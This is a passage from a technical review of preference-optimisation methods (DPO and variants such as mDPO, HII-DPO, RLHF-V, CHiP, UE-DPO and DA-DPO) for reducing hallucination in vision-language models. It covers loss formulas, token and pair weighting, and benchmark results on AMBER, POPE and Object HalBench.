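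OPPO doesn't remove unconditional preferences either. It widened the gap between accurate and hallucinated answers by 0.50 with the image and by 0.51 without it. That is a better balance than DPO's 0.44 and 0.53, but most of the preference still doesn't depend on the image.

### The cost of penalising true statements

Training on image pairs penalizes the whole answer for the damaged image, although parts of it may still be right. Suppose the preferred answer is "A red bus is at the kerb and two people are waiting", and the crop removes the people but leaves the bus. The image loss then makes "a red bus" less probable, even though the cropped image still shows one.

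In *HII-DPO*, Yang and colleagues argue that this makes models overly cautious and erodes knowledge from supervised fine-tuning. When they retested mDPO, accuracy on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, fell from 58.2% to 47.3% with LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 61.2% to 55.7% with the 13B model. The three hallucination benchmarks Wang and colleagues used couldn't have revealed these large losses.

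Such losses may also have causes other than image pairs. Zou and colleagues used KIE-HVQA, another test of reading text in images, but with long instructions. Accuracy fell from 43.5% to 29.0% after DPO, 27.8% after mDPO and 31.6% after OPPO. It fell nearly as much with ordinary DPO as with mDPO, so most of the loss on this test must come from something the methods share. Zou and colleagues suggest that training a small model against hallucination weakens its ability to follow long instructions.

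HII-DPO removes something from the image too, but then compares two answers to the altered image:

1. An object detector finds an object in a photograph, such as the sink in a bathroom, and a program masks it. They repeat this until the detector no longer finds the object.
2. The model describes the altered image ten times. The method keeps the image only if at least five descriptions mention the missing object.
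3. The model continues a description sentence by sentence. The detector checks which objects in each sentence are really there.
4. A sentence with only real objects is preferred to one with a hallucinated object. Both follow the same earlier text.

The loss is ordinary DPO, so $Z$ cancels, and true statements about the altered image carry no penalty. The scene also makes the dispreferred sentence plausible, so a general preference for plausible text no longer lowers the loss. However, the model could still lower the loss by learning never to mention sinks in bathrooms, whether or not they are there. Measuring object coverage would reveal this, but Yang and colleagues don't report it in their main results.

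They also built a benchmark of about 800 altered images that mislead several models. LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned the object missing from the image in 68.6% of its descriptions before training, 53.2% after mDPO and 18.8% after HII-DPO. When asked directly whether the object was visible, it wrongly said yes 52.2%, 50.7% and 28.1% of the time, respectively. HII-DPO has an advantage here because it trains on images made in the same way, although from different photographs.

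Yang and colleagues also used their altered images in image pairs, which they added to the training data of the sentence-level method that HII-DPO builds on. The pairs cut that method's rate of mentioning the missing object from 38.8% to 8.6%, the lowest in the paper. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.0% on VQAv2, a large set of ordinary image questions, and from 58.2% to 57.5% on TextVQA. Precisely altered images may avoid most of the damage that mDPO's crops caused, though the two runs also differ in their other training data.

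### Answers written without the image

Zhang, Tang and their co-authors keep the image intact and change where the dispreferred answers come from. The model writes one dispreferred answer with the image hidden, as in Favero and colleagues' method, and another with the question hidden, which tends to produce irrelevant detail.

Some of these answers turn out to be right. Without the image, a model may guess that a bear is brown, and most of the time it will be. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a loss that pays less attention to pairs that may be mislabelled. With $u$ for the reward margin, it is

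$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1 - \sigma(u)^{\kappa}}{\kappa}, \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1.$$

As $\kappa$ approaches zero, this loss becomes the DPO loss. A pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(u)^{\kappa}\sigma(-u)$, compared with $\sigma(-u)$ in DPO. If the policy ranks a pair wrongly by a margin of 3, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.95, while this loss with $\kappa = 1$ gives it 0.045. The researchers took a small average margin in a batch as a sign of noisy labels, so the method raises $\kappa$ for such batches.

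They report improvements of about 19.5% and 18.6% over DPO on the original dataset, in measures of bias and of reliance on language. The risk is that a correct label can look like noise. If the model strongly associates bears with brown, it may rank a polar bear pair wrongly for a long time, and this loss would then give that pair almost no weight.

The next table compares the methods by what differs between the two sides of each pair. The AMBER figures are percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after training.

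| Method | Same on both sides | Different | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, in Wang and colleagues' test | image | answer | 34.7 → 34.5 | 51.8 → 55.1 |
| mDPO | answer | original or cropped image | 34.7 → 24.5 | 51.8 → 52.4 |
| PEA-DPO | answer | original or masked image | 36.4 → 10.3 | 51.0 → 46.7 |
| OPPO | answer | enlarged, original or noisy image | 40.4 → 14.9 | 50.1 → 59.3 |
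| HII-DPO | altered image | true or hallucinated sentence | 35.5 → 13.5 | not given |

All the methods except HII-DPO also train on ordinary preference pairs, and they use different datasets, so readers can't use the figures to rank the losses. PEA-DPO has a low hallucination rate but also lower coverage, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the model may leave out ambiguous details. PEA-DPO's accuracy on MMMU, a test of specialist knowledge, also fell from 32.1% to 30.8%, although it gained almost 3 points on questions about diagrams. OPPO improved both AMBER measures, but its loss has extra terms for individual words and phrases.

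### When the image and the text disagree

A model that uses its image properly shouldn't simply trust images more. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, September 2026) examined what models do when an image and a text conflict. The images were pictures of written passages, so the same content could appear in either form. In the main test, the model received one passage as text and another as an image. The two passages supported different answers, and both contradicted a fact the model already knew.

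The researchers measured which source the model followed with

$$G = 100 \times \frac{\text{image rate} - \text{text rate}}{\text{image rate} + \text{text rate}},$$

where each rate is the share of cases in which the model gave that source's answer three times out of three. A score of 100 means that it followed only the image, and −100 only the text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever source came last.

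Lee and colleagues then trained this model with DPO on 1,834 pairs. Each pair had a question and an image of a misleading passage, with the true answer preferred to the one in the image.

| Order of the sources | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Image, then text | −68.9 | −88.1 |
| Text, then image | 68.5 | 65.6 |

When the text came last, the model already tended to follow it over the misleading image, and DPO strengthened that tendency. Among answers that consistently followed one source, the share following the image fell from about 16% to 6%. When the image came last, DPO had little effect, and that share fell only from 84% to 83%.

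Supervised fine-tuning on similar examples worked better in a separate run. It moved the score from 73.8 to 52.0 when the image came last, and from −69.0 to −67.1 when the text came last. But that run used a higher learning rate and added 786 examples in which an image and a claim contradicted each other, so the difference may not come from the loss.

The DPO pairs trained the model only to treat the image as wrong. Because they included no cases in which the image was right and the text was wrong, they did not train the model to weigh the two sources evenly.

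## Weighting individual words and examples in the loss

A preference pair has one label for two whole answers, even when the choice depended on a single word. Suppose a model describes the photograph of the red bus in 60 words, and its only mistake is calling the bus blue. A judge prefers another description because of that word. DPO then lowers the log-probability of all 60 words with equal weight, including the 59 correct ones.

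Giving every token the same weight in the loss doesn't change their scores equally. A step that lowers a token's log-probability changes its score (logit) in proportion to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave the token, so the scores of words the model was sure of barely change. Suppose each word in a 60-word response is one token, and the model gave 40 of them a probability of 0.99 and the other 20, including "blue", a probability of 0.40. The changes are then proportional to 0.01 for each of the 40 and 0.60 for each of the 20, which add up to 12.4. "Blue" receives about 5% of that total, and most of the rest goes to harmless choices of wording, such as "stands" instead of "waits".

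Pairs made by correcting an answer reduce the problem, but only for the words before the error.

### Heavier weights on corrected words

For RLHF-V, whose annotators rewrote only the false passages, Yu and colleagues replaced an answer's log-probability in the DPO loss with a weighted average. With $y_c$ for the corrected tokens and $y_u$ for the unchanged ones, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_t \in y_u} \log \pi(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{y_t \in y_c} \log \pi(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|.$$

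They set $\gamma = 5$. In the 60-word example, this raises the share of the push that falls on "blue" from 5% to 20%.

Dividing by $N$ also stops long answers from getting larger rewards and makes the margin much smaller. Suppose training multiplies the probability of "red" by 55 and divides that of "blue" by 55, which changes each log-probability by 4. With $\beta = 0.5$, as in RLHF-V, an unweighted sum gives a margin of 4, and the pair's weight in the gradient falls to 0.02. The weighted average gives a margin of 0.31 and a weight of 0.42, so the pair keeps nearly its full influence.

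On the 146 questions that people checked, the base model, the 13-billion-parameter Muffin, hallucinated in 74.7% of its answers. Fine-tuning on VQAv2, without preference pairs, reduced this to 65.1%. Adding ordinary DPO on the 1,400 corrections reduced it to 57.5%, and using the weighted loss instead reduced it to 55.5%, a difference of three answers. The weighted loss reduced errors about positions but increased errors about numbers from 11.6% to 14.4%. If the unweighted run used the standard DPO sum, it also lacked the division by $N$, so even this small gain may not come from the heavier weight.

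The corrections themselves made a larger difference. A model trained on 200 of them hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF.

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, kept the ordinary DPO loss and added three others to it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CHiP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{segment}} + 0.1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}.$$

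The segment loss is the RLHF-V loss. A program finds the hallucinated segments by listing every stretch of more than two tokens in the dispreferred answer that doesn't occur in the preferred one. When only a colour is wrong, the segment therefore also includes neighbouring words, as in "a blue bus". The image loss uses image preference pairs in which the second image is noisy.

The token loss compares the policy with the reference model at every position, using

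$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \text{sg}\big(\beta D(y^+)\big) - \beta D(y^-), \qquad D(y) = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid m,q,y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m,q,y_{<t})\big).$$

The symbol sg means that the gradient ignores that term. As printed, the loss falls only when the policy moves away from the reference model on the dispreferred answer. This applies at every position in the answer, without singling out the false words.

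Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on about 5,000 RLHF-V pairs and removed the losses in turn. Both columns are hallucination rates in per cent.

| Losses | Object HalBench, response-level | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 14.1 | 42.7 |
| Answer (ordinary DPO) | 11.0 | 43.8 |
| Answer, segment, token | 9.2 | 42.4 |
| Answer, image | 9.8 | 41.7 |
| Answer, image, token | 8.6 | 40.6 |
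| Answer, image, segment | 6.1 | 40.8 |
| All four | 4.9 | 39.6 |

This is better evidence for weighting words than the RLHF-V result. Adding the segment loss to the answer and image losses cut the Object HalBench rate from 9.8% to 6.1% on the same data. But the segment loss had a weight of $\lambda = 3$ for this model, so adding it also shifted the balance from image pairs to text pairs. Without image pairs, the segment and token losses together lowered the rate by only 1.8 points, or five or six descriptions out of 300. The full method also lowered AMBER's object coverage from 61.0% to 57.8%, while ordinary DPO left it unchanged.

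### Weighting by the severity of the error

Inventing a person is usually a worse hallucination than getting a colour wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced HSA-DPO, a method that takes this difference in severity into account. GPT-4 and GPT-4V labelled the hallucinations in a small set of answers, sentence by sentence, and scored each as minor (1), moderate (2) or major (3). A detector trained on these labels checked new answers, and LLaVA rewrote the faulty ones to produce the preferred answers.

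The loss multiplies the whole dispreferred term by the average severity $S$ over the answer's sentences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid m,q)} - S\, \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid m,q)}\right).$$

This doesn't help identify the wrong word, because every word in the answer gets the same factor. Correct sentences count as zero in the average, so the factor is often below 1. For a four-sentence description, $S$ is 0.25 with one wrong colour and 0.75 with one invented person, so in both cases the loss pushes down the dispreferred answer less than ordinary DPO does. The loss then has the same form as DPO-Shift, so any benefit could come from protecting the preferred answer's probability rather than from prioritising serious errors.

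On LLaVA-1.5, ordinary DPO with the new pairs cut the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 46.3% to 6.7%, and adding the severity weight cut it to 5.3%. On AMBER, the hallucination rate fell from 36.4% to 15.5% with the new pairs and to 13.4% with the weight. The detector mattered far more than the weight. When LLaVA rewrote answers without being told what was wrong with them, the Object HalBench rate after training was 42.1%.

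Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) found no benefit from the weight in a replication reported in *Beyond Seeing*. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for one epoch on the 8,386 pairs that Xiao's team had released. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 53.0% to 37.7% with ordinary DPO and to 38.0% with HSA-DPO, a difference of one description. On AMBER, the rates were 25.2% and 25.1%. These are single runs, and both reduced hallucination much less than the original training did, so the weight might still matter in longer training.

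Alqahtani and colleagues also tried a loss that requires a larger margin for more severe errors. With their settings, severity shifts the margin by at most 0.05, which raises a pair's initial weight in the gradient only from 0.500 to 0.512. They trained with this loss on two versions of the data. For both, AI judges checked the pairs and LLaVA repaired some of the rejected ones, but for one version the judges' instructions included two worked examples. The Object HalBench rates were 36.0% without the examples and 40.3% with them. Small changes to the data, or chance, therefore had a larger effect than the severity weight in either study.

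### Pairs built around objects

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi et al., 2025) presents Entity-centric Multimodal Preference Optimization (EMPO), which identifies the words that matter while constructing the preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini lists the objects in the question and answer, a detector finds them in the image, and an image generator removes or replaces 30% of them. GPT-4o-mini also edits the question to mention a wrong object or attribute.

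EMPO adds up three DPO losses, one each for pairs of answers, images and questions. The theoretical objection to image pairs also applies to question pairs, because $Z(m,q)$ depends on the question and doesn't cancel. All three losses give words for the selected objects a weight of 0.7 and other words 0.3, a ratio of about 2.3, compared with 5 in RLHF-V.

Wu's team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs from RLAIF-V and tested each part of EMPO on Object HalBench. The response-level hallucination rate was 52.3% before training, 19.1% after ordinary DPO and 7.2% after EMPO. Removing the word weights raised EMPO's rate to 7.5%, a difference of about one description in 300. Removing the image pairs raised it to 10.8%, and removing the question pairs raised it to 8.5%. On MMHal-Bench, removing the word weights raised the hallucination rate from 25.6% to 28.1%, a difference of two or three questions.

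The source of the answer pairs had a much larger effect. With POVID's data instead, EMPO only reached 38.1% on Object HalBench.

### Weights from the model's own uncertainty

Corrections and object lists aren't available for every dataset, so some methods get the weights from the model. *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), or TPO, rewards tokens according to how strongly they depend on the image. One way to measure this sensitivity is to compare a token's raw score $s$ for the clear image $m$ with its score for a noisy copy $m'$:

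$$\Delta_t = s(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t}) - s(y_t \mid m',q,y_{<t}).$$

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* that weighting tokens by their sensitivity to the image reinforces what the model already recognises well. A token is sensitive to the image because the model has recognised the thing it names. A detail that the model overlooks has low sensitivity, so it gets little weight even though it is what the model needs to learn.

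Their method, UE-DPO, looks for tokens that the image should support but doesn't. Let $\hat y_t$ be the token the model finds most probable when it sees only the noisy image. The uncertainty is

$$u_t = s(\hat y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t}) - s(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t}),$$

with both scores taken from the clear image. It is positive when the model still favours its guess from the noisy image over the word in the answer.

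Suppose the preferred answer mentions a red bus and two people. From the noisy image, the model predicts "blue" and "three" instead. With the clear image, "red" scores 7 and "blue" 3, so the uncertainty for "red" is 3 − 7 = −4. "Two" scores 5 and "three" 6, so the uncertainty for "two" is 6 − 5 = 1. UE-DPO therefore emphasises "two", whereas a method based on sensitivity would emphasise "red", which the model already gets right.

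In the preferred answer, UE-DPO selects the 40% of tokens with the lowest sensitivity and raises their weights from 1 to as much as $1+\alpha$, depending on their uncertainty. In the dispreferred answer, it selects the 40% with the highest sensitivity and lowers their weights to as little as $1-\alpha$, to avoid punishing correct details. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\alpha$ is 0.3. With $\lambda_t$ for a token's weight, the implicit reward becomes

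$$\beta \sum_t \big[\lambda_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t})\big].$$

UE-DPO applies the weight only to the policy's log-probabilities, so the margin no longer starts at zero. Suppose each answer has 40 affected tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and their weights are 1.15 in the preferred answer and 0.85 in the dispreferred one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin starts at −1.2, and the pair's initial weight in the gradient is 0.77 instead of 0.50. UE-DPO therefore gives every pair more weight in the gradient, in addition to favouring certain words. Giving the same weights to random tokens would show how much the choice of words matters.

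On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the benefit depended on the data:

| Training | MMHal-Bench rating, RLHF-V data | AMBER Hal (%), RLHF-V data | MMHal-Bench rating, RLAIF-V data | AMBER Hal (%), RLAIF-V data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.26 | 22.9 | 2.73 | 13.4 |
| Weights in the dispreferred answer only | 2.51 | 21.7 | 2.65 | 14.1 |
| Weights in the preferred answer only | 2.73 | 17.1 | 2.84 | 12.8 |
| UE-DPO | 2.82 | 17.4 | 2.95 | 12.5 |

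UE-DPO lowered the AMBER rate by 5.5 points when trained on 5,700 RLHF-V pairs, which is too large a drop to be due to chance in the choice of test images. The drop was 0.9 points with 16,000 RLAIF-V pairs, which is small enough that it could be chance. Ordinary DPO trained on the RLAIF-V pairs also beat UE-DPO trained on the RLHF-V pairs.

UE-DPO also lowered the AMBER rate of the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on RLHF-V data, from 44.4% to 14.7%, compared with 22.6% after DPO. Zhang and colleagues don't report object coverage, so the rate may have fallen because the models mention fewer objects. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 90.0% to 86.2% with DPO and 85.1% with UE-DPO, which the paper attributes to the model answering "yes" less often.

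The comparison with TPO only partly supports the objection. With the same RLHF-V data, UE-DPO's MMHal-Bench rating was clearly higher than TPO's for LLaVA-1.5-7B (2.82 to 2.47), but only slightly higher for the 13B model (2.76 to 2.72). TPO had slightly higher yes/no accuracy on AMBER with both models.

High uncertainty can also mean that the model can't see something in the image. In one of the paper's examples, UE-DPO puts extra weight on the words "other people", which refer to tiny figures in the distance. If the image encoder doesn't capture those figures, the extra weight trains the model to guess, as supervised fine-tuning can.

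Text-only research has used attention as another internal signal. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model to judge the two answers and weight each token by how much attention it receives. The method needs two extra passes through the model per example and improved results on three tests of text conversation.

### Easy and hard pairs

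Weights can also differ between pairs. *DA-DPO* argues that DPO overfits to easy pairs, in which one answer is obviously better. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90% of a dataset of 180,000 pairs and tracked the rewards on the rest. Rewards stayed lower for hard pairs than for easy ones throughout training, with little variation between three runs. Because the model was not trained on these pairs, the gap shows uneven learning rather than overfitting in the usual sense. Models often lost accuracy on general benchmarks, which is a stronger sign of harm.

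DA-DPO estimates difficulty without training a new model:

1. Compute how much better the preferred answer matches the image than the dispreferred one does, according to CLIP.
2. Compute how much higher the preferred answer's log-probability is under LLaVA-1.5-7B.
3. Express each gap as a number of standard deviations from the dataset's average, $z$, and convert it to a value between 0 and 1 with the normal distribution function $\Phi$.
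4. Average the two values, weighting each by how often that model ranks the pairs correctly ($a_C$ for CLIP and $a_L$ for LLaVA).

The result sets a multiplier for $\beta$:

$$\hat\beta = 1 + \frac{a_C\, \Phi(z_C) + a_L\, \Phi(z_L)}{a_C + a_L}.$$

It is close to 1 for the hardest pairs and close to 2 for the easiest. The LLaVA gap compares sums over tokens, so a pair can look easy just because the dispreferred answer is longer.

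At the start of training, the multiplier gives easy pairs more weight, although the paper describes it as giving them less. If $u$ is the margin without the multiplier, a pair's influence on the update is proportional to $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta u)$. At a margin of zero, this is 1.0 for the easiest pairs and 0.5 for the hardest. The two are equal at a margin of about 0.88. At a margin of 2, the easiest pairs have less influence than the hardest, at 0.04 compared with 0.12.

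On LLaVA-1.5-7B, GQA accuracy was 62.0% before preference training, 45.3% after DPO and 59.8% after DA-DPO. The corresponding AMBER hallucination rates were 36.4%, 35.7% and 28.0%. However, the DPO figures come from a model that another team trained and released. The drop in GQA accuracy was much smaller for the 13B model, from 63.0% to 60.9% with DPO and 61.5% with DA-DPO. DA-DPO also lowered AMBER hallucination rates when trained on two other datasets, from 34.5% to 29.7% with 10,000 VLFeedback pairs and from 33.7% to 27.6% with the LLaVA-RLHF pairs.

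These gains may come from a higher average $\beta$ rather than from treating pairs differently. The multiplier averages about 1.5, so DA-DPO raises the typical $\beta$ from 0.2 to about 0.3. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model, which by itself could preserve accuracy on general questions. Ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.3$ would be a fairer comparison.

The paper's tests give mixed support to the idea that hard pairs teach more. The researchers split the data into quarters by difficulty and ran ordinary DPO on each. When they measured difficulty with CLIP, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 41.3% for the hardest quarter and 52.7% for the easiest. When they used LLaVA, the rates were almost the same, at 46.7% and 46.3%. Some of the hardest pairs are probably mislabelled, with a dispreferred answer that is correct. Dropping the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs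 raised GQA accuracy to between 53% and 56%, but lowered the score on SeedBench, a broad multiple-choice test, from 57.7% to between 50% and 52%.

Other work favours easier pairs instead. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained text-only models on 5,000 pairs at each of three difficulty levels and found that models learned more slowly from hard pairs and performed worse. It links this to likelihood displacement and starts training with the easy pairs. For vision-language models, *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) gives the lowest weight to pairs whose answers are nearly identical or merely rephrase each other. A pair can be hard because only a small detail makes one answer better or because both answers are equally good, and only the first kind deserves more weight.

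### Better weights or better data

The next table shows how many percentage points the hallucination rate fell after training on the pairs with the unweighted loss, and how many more it fell when the researchers added the weights.

| Method and model | Training pairs | Benchmark | Fall without weights | Further fall with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, Muffin-13B | 1,400 corrections | 146 questions checked by people | 7.6 | 2.0 |
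| CHiP, LLaVA-1.6-7B | RLHF-V | Object HalBench | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| HSA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5 | detected and rewritten errors | Object HalBench | 39.6 | 1.4 |
| HSA-DPO, replication | the same source | Object HalBench | 15.3 | −0.3 |
| EMPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLAIF-V with edited images and questions | Object HalBench | 44.8 | 0.3 |
| UE-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLHF-V | AMBER | 11.8 | 5.5 |
| UE-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLAIF-V | AMBER | 21.3 | 0.9 |
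| DA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback | AMBER | 1.9 | 4.8 |

The RLHF-V row starts from the model already fine-tuned on VQAv2, and the CHiP row counts image pairs as part of the unweighted loss.

In most rows, the pairs account for far more of the improvement than the weights. The weights removed about 5 more points only where unweighted training had removed fewer than 12. This is partly because successful training leaves fewer errors to remove. But UE-DPO gained only 0.9 points on the RLAIF-V pairs when the rate was still 13.4%, so weighting seems to help mainly when ordinary DPO learns little from the pairs. These results favour getting better pairs before adding weights, if a developer can.

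## Effects on hallucination and answer accuracy

In the best runs, DPO cut the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5, the most widely tested model, by more than half. Newer base models have usually improved much less, and some published methods had almost no effect when other researchers retested them. Many models trained with DPO also name fewer objects, answer "no" more often or lose accuracy on ordinary questions.

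### Retesting published methods

Yang and colleagues compared OPA-DPO with earlier work by retesting the models other teams had released, or by copying figures from published papers when no model was available. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B as percentages. The POPE results are for its hardest part, where the questions are about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

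| Training | Figures | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, response-level | POPE accuracy | POPE precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | retested | 34.7 | 51.6 | 61 | 55.7 | 84.9 | 89.1 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | retested | 46.6 | 53.2 | 71 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 87.2 |
| HA-DPO | retested | 35.6 | 52.1 | 65 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| POVID | retested | 34.3 | 51.3 | 60 | 50.7 | 84.8 | 89.0 |
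| HALVA | copied | 32.2 | 53.0 | 54 | 41.4 | – | – |
| mDPO | copied | 24.5 | 52.4 | 54 | 35.7 | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | retested | 16.2 | 50.4 | 38 | 16.0 | 81.6 | 95.0 |
| OPA-DPO, fine-tuning stage only | own method | 23.2 | 52.8 | 52 | 28.0 | 82.5 | 95.4 |
| OPA-DPO | own method | 11.6 | 47.9 | 45 | 13.0 | 82.6 | 95.6 |

LLaVA-RLHF used PPO instead of DPO, and HALVA used a different loss that penalises hallucinated phrases directly. Of the DPO methods, RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO made a large difference on all three hallucination benchmarks, while HA-DPO and POVID changed little. RLAIF-V did better than OPA-DPO on MMHal-Bench, but only by about seven questions.

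Nam and Jeong's AMBER hallucination rates for the two strongest methods, RLAIF-V (15.8%) and OPA-DPO (13.7%), are similar to those in Yang and colleagues' retest. But their rates for HA-DPO (30.9%) and POVID (28.7%) are about 5 points lower, even though their rate for the untrained model is higher, at 36.8%. *DA-DPO* lists HA-DPO at only 19.7%. The reported effect of HA-DPO therefore ranges from no reduction in hallucination to halving it, depending on the paper.

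When Nam and Jeong trained a model with their own method five times, the AMBER rate had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so a difference of a point or two between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

All these comparisons come from papers that introduce a competing method. The replication by Alqahtani and colleagues comes closest to an independent check, although they also proposed their own variant. In their replication, ordinary DPO lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 35.9% to 25.2% and CHAIR from 7.7% to 5.2%, while object coverage fell from 51.7% to 49.9%. The reduction in hallucination is clear, but much smaller than in the best published results.

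### How caution alone can lower the rate

A model can lower its hallucination rate by leaving out objects it is unsure about. Suppose that every photograph contains nine objects, and that a model always names four correctly and then guesses a fifth, with a 65% chance of being right. It hallucinates in 35% of its descriptions and covers an average of 4.65 of the nine objects, or 51.7%. If it left out the guess, it would never hallucinate, but it would cover only four objects, or 44.4%.

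Now suppose that training leads the model to include the guess in only one description out of three, chosen at random. Its scores would change almost exactly as LLaVA's did with OPA-DPO:

| | AMBER Hal (%) | CHAIR (%) | Cover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, always guessing | 35.0 | 7.0 | 51.7 |
| Example, guessing one time in three | 11.7 | 2.3 | 46.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B before training | 34.7 | 7.7 | 51.6 |
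| LLaVA-1.5-7B after OPA-DPO | 11.6 | 2.2 | 47.9 |

The example takes LLaVA's starting point and its fall in hallucination as given, and the 4.8-point drop in coverage follows from the arithmetic. OPA-DPO's coverage dropped 3.7 points, but a model that left out its least certain guesses first would also lose less than the example does. These scores therefore can't show whether OPA-DPO taught LLaVA to recognise objects better or only to leave out doubtful ones. Lee's experiment with early stopping suggests that omission matters a great deal.

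Feng and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation for PEA-DPO by measuring recall (object coverage) on Object HalBench. PEA-DPO had a recall of 52.3% and a response-level hallucination rate of 4.3%, compared with 43.3% and 13.3% for OPA-DPO, so its lead doesn't come from naming fewer objects. But the comparison leaves out the untrained LLaVA, so it doesn't measure how much the training itself lowered recall. On AMBER, PEA-DPO did lower coverage.

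DPO can also increase the share of descriptions with at least one false object. In *DA-DPO*'s tests, ordinary DPO on 180,000 pairs raised this share from 33.9% to 45.7% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, even though CHAIR fell from 7.1% to 6.6%. Coverage rose from 52.4% to 61.9%, and naming more objects gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each mention independently has a 6.6% chance of being false, a description with six mentions has a 34% chance of containing an error, and one with nine has a 46% chance.

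A low hallucination rate doesn't always indicate a better model. On AMBER, Feng and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 75.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B after PEA-DPO. But Gemini covered 78.0% of the objects, compared with 46.7% for LLaVA, and had a higher rating on MMHal-Bench, at 3.55 to 3.02.

### Yes/no questions

On POPE, OPA-DPO raised precision from 89.1% to 95.6% but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 82.6%. This happened because the model said "yes" less often. Yang and colleagues don't report recall, but it follows from the other two figures. Half of the 3,000 questions are about objects that are present, so with accuracy $A$ and precision $P$, recall is

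$$R = \frac{P(2A-1)}{2P-1}.$$

This gives the following approximate numbers of "yes" answers:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | "Yes" for 1,500 present objects | "Yes" for 1,500 absent objects | "Yes" as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,194 | 146 | 45% |
| After OPA-DPO's fine-tuning stage | 1,026 | 50 | 36% |
| After all of OPA-DPO | 1,025 | 47 | 36% |
| After RLAIF-V | 1,000 | 53 | 35% |

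OPA-DPO removed 99 false "yes" answers, but the model also missed 169 more objects that were in the images. Nearly all of this shift toward answering "no" came from supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. Preference training can apparently cause the shift too, since RLAIF-V produced one just as large without OPA-DPO's fine-tuning stage.

The size of the loss also depends on which answer the benchmark treats as the positive class when it calculates F1. POPE uses "yes", and OPA-DPO lowers F1 from about 84.1 to 79.7. If "no" were the positive class, as in AMBER, the same answers would give a drop from 85.7 to 84.8.

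Alqahtani and colleagues found a much smaller shift after one epoch of DPO. Precision rose from 89.9% to 90.6%, recall fell from 79.1% to 78.1%, and F1 fell from 84.2 to 83.9. *DA-DPO* reports five runs with ordinary DPO, across three base models and three datasets. F1 on POPE fell in all five, by 0.9 to 1.5 points, while F1 on AMBER rose in four. Simply answering "no" more often could produce this pattern.

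Some training data does seem to improve yes/no answers more generally. In *P²-DPO*'s tests, DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 on both POPE and AMBER. On AMBER, F1 rose from 83.2 to 90.7 for questions about whether an object is present, from 64.1 to 72.6 for attributes such as colour and number, and from 62.4 to 64.6 for relations between objects. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same training raised F1 for presence from 97.3 to 98.5 but lowered it slightly for attributes and relations.

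### Short answers and visual perception

*DA-DPO*'s five runs also show what ordinary DPO did to short-answer accuracy. The last column adds LLaVA-Bench's ratings of free-text answers.

| Base model | Training pairs | GQA | SeedBench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 180,000 | 62.0 → 45.3 | 66.1 → 57.8 | 63.8 → 70.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback, 10,000 | 62.0 → 59.8 | 66.1 → 63.5 | 63.8 → 72.1 |
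| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-RLHF, 10,000 | 62.0 → 60.7 | 66.1 → 64.5 | 63.8 → 68.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 180,000 | 63.0 → 60.9 | 67.5 → 53.5 | 71.2 → 74.1 |
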